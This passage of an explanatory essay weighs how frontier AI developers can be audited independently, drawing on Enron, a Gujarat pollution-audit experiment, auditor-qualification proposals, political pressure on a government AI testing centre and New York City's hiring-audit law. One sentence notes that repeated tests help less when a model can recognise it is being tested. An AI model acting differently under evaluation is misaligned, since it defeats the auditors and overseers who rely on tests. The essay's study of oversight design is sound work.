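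METR says it has not taken payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although they have given it free access to models. The accord leaves open who pays for audits, but a company will normally pay the auditor it hires.

Illinois's law is closest to SB 1047, because both use audits to check compliance. Such an audit can only be as demanding as the rules it checks, so a developer whose safety framework contains few firm commitments could follow it and pass, even with a dangerous model. The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed could notice dangers that no rule mentions, but they would have access only as long as the company allowed it, unless Congress made that access compulsory.

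### Auditors whom the company pays

Critics of audits argue that a company will choose an auditor who is unlikely to embarrass it, and that the resulting report will do more to reassure the public than to inform it. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts while earning about $52 million a year from the company, more than half of it for work other than auditing.

The best evidence comes from a field experiment with factories in Gujarat, India, which the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published in 2013. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors reported that about 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but about 59% did. Even if every plant they reported was over the limit, so were 52 of every 93 plants that received a clean report. A clean report therefore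 lowered the chance that a plant was breaking the rule only from 59% to 56%.

For some of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate reports. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution. Because the changes were made together, the experiment cannot show which had the largest effect.

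The experiment is a strong argument against letting developers choose their own auditors, but its remedy would be harder to copy in AI. Pollution has a legal limit and a standard method of measurement. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, warns that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, so two honest auditors may disagree about the same model. Repeating a test also helps less when the model can recognise the test.

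Auditors themselves have asked for rules. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from competitors who undercut them. A company that wants only a certificate has no reason to pay for months of work if another auditor will issue one in two weeks.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, proposes minimum qualifications for auditors, disclosure of commercial relationships, published methods and independent reviews of auditors' work. She also wants reports to state what the auditor left out, because readers may take approval of a few controls as approval of the whole system. Her firm sells AI audits, so it would gain from a requirement to buy them and perhaps from rules that kept out less established competitors. The proposals are still sensible, but none of them would stop a developer from choosing the qualified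 auditor it expected to be most lenient.

A company can also fund an auditor without controlling the auditor's income. Meta pays for the Oversight Board through a trust that Meta cannot revoke. The board reviews the company's decisions about what people may post. Two days after the accord, the board argued in *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026) that AI oversight needs careful design.

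After Enron collapsed, Congress required an independent committee of each listed company's board to hire the company's auditor. It also banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and created a public body to inspect the auditors. The accord includes a board committee but no body to inspect auditors.

The obvious candidate for that job is the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. But PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. An inspector that answers to the president might go easy on companies he likes and be harsh with those he has quarrelled with, such as Anthropic. The government evaluators in the draft SAFE AI Act would remove the commercial conflict of interest but not this political one.

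Requiring an audit also does not guarantee that one takes place. Since July 2023 New York City has enforced a law that requires employers to have an independent auditor check certain automated hiring tools for bias, and to publish the results. *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, describes a search of 391 employers' websites that found only 18 audit reports. Employers could largely decide for themselves whether the law covered their tools, so the researchers could not tell whether an employer with no posted report had broken it.

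Access to a company's records may matter as much as access to its models. Duball cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had ignored employees' concerns about security months before the Hugging Face break-in. An auditor might have found those warnings by reading internal messages and interviewing staff, but not by testing the finished model. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, wants developers to keep records as events happen, because an auditor who arrives after an accident otherwise has to rely on what the company chose to write down.
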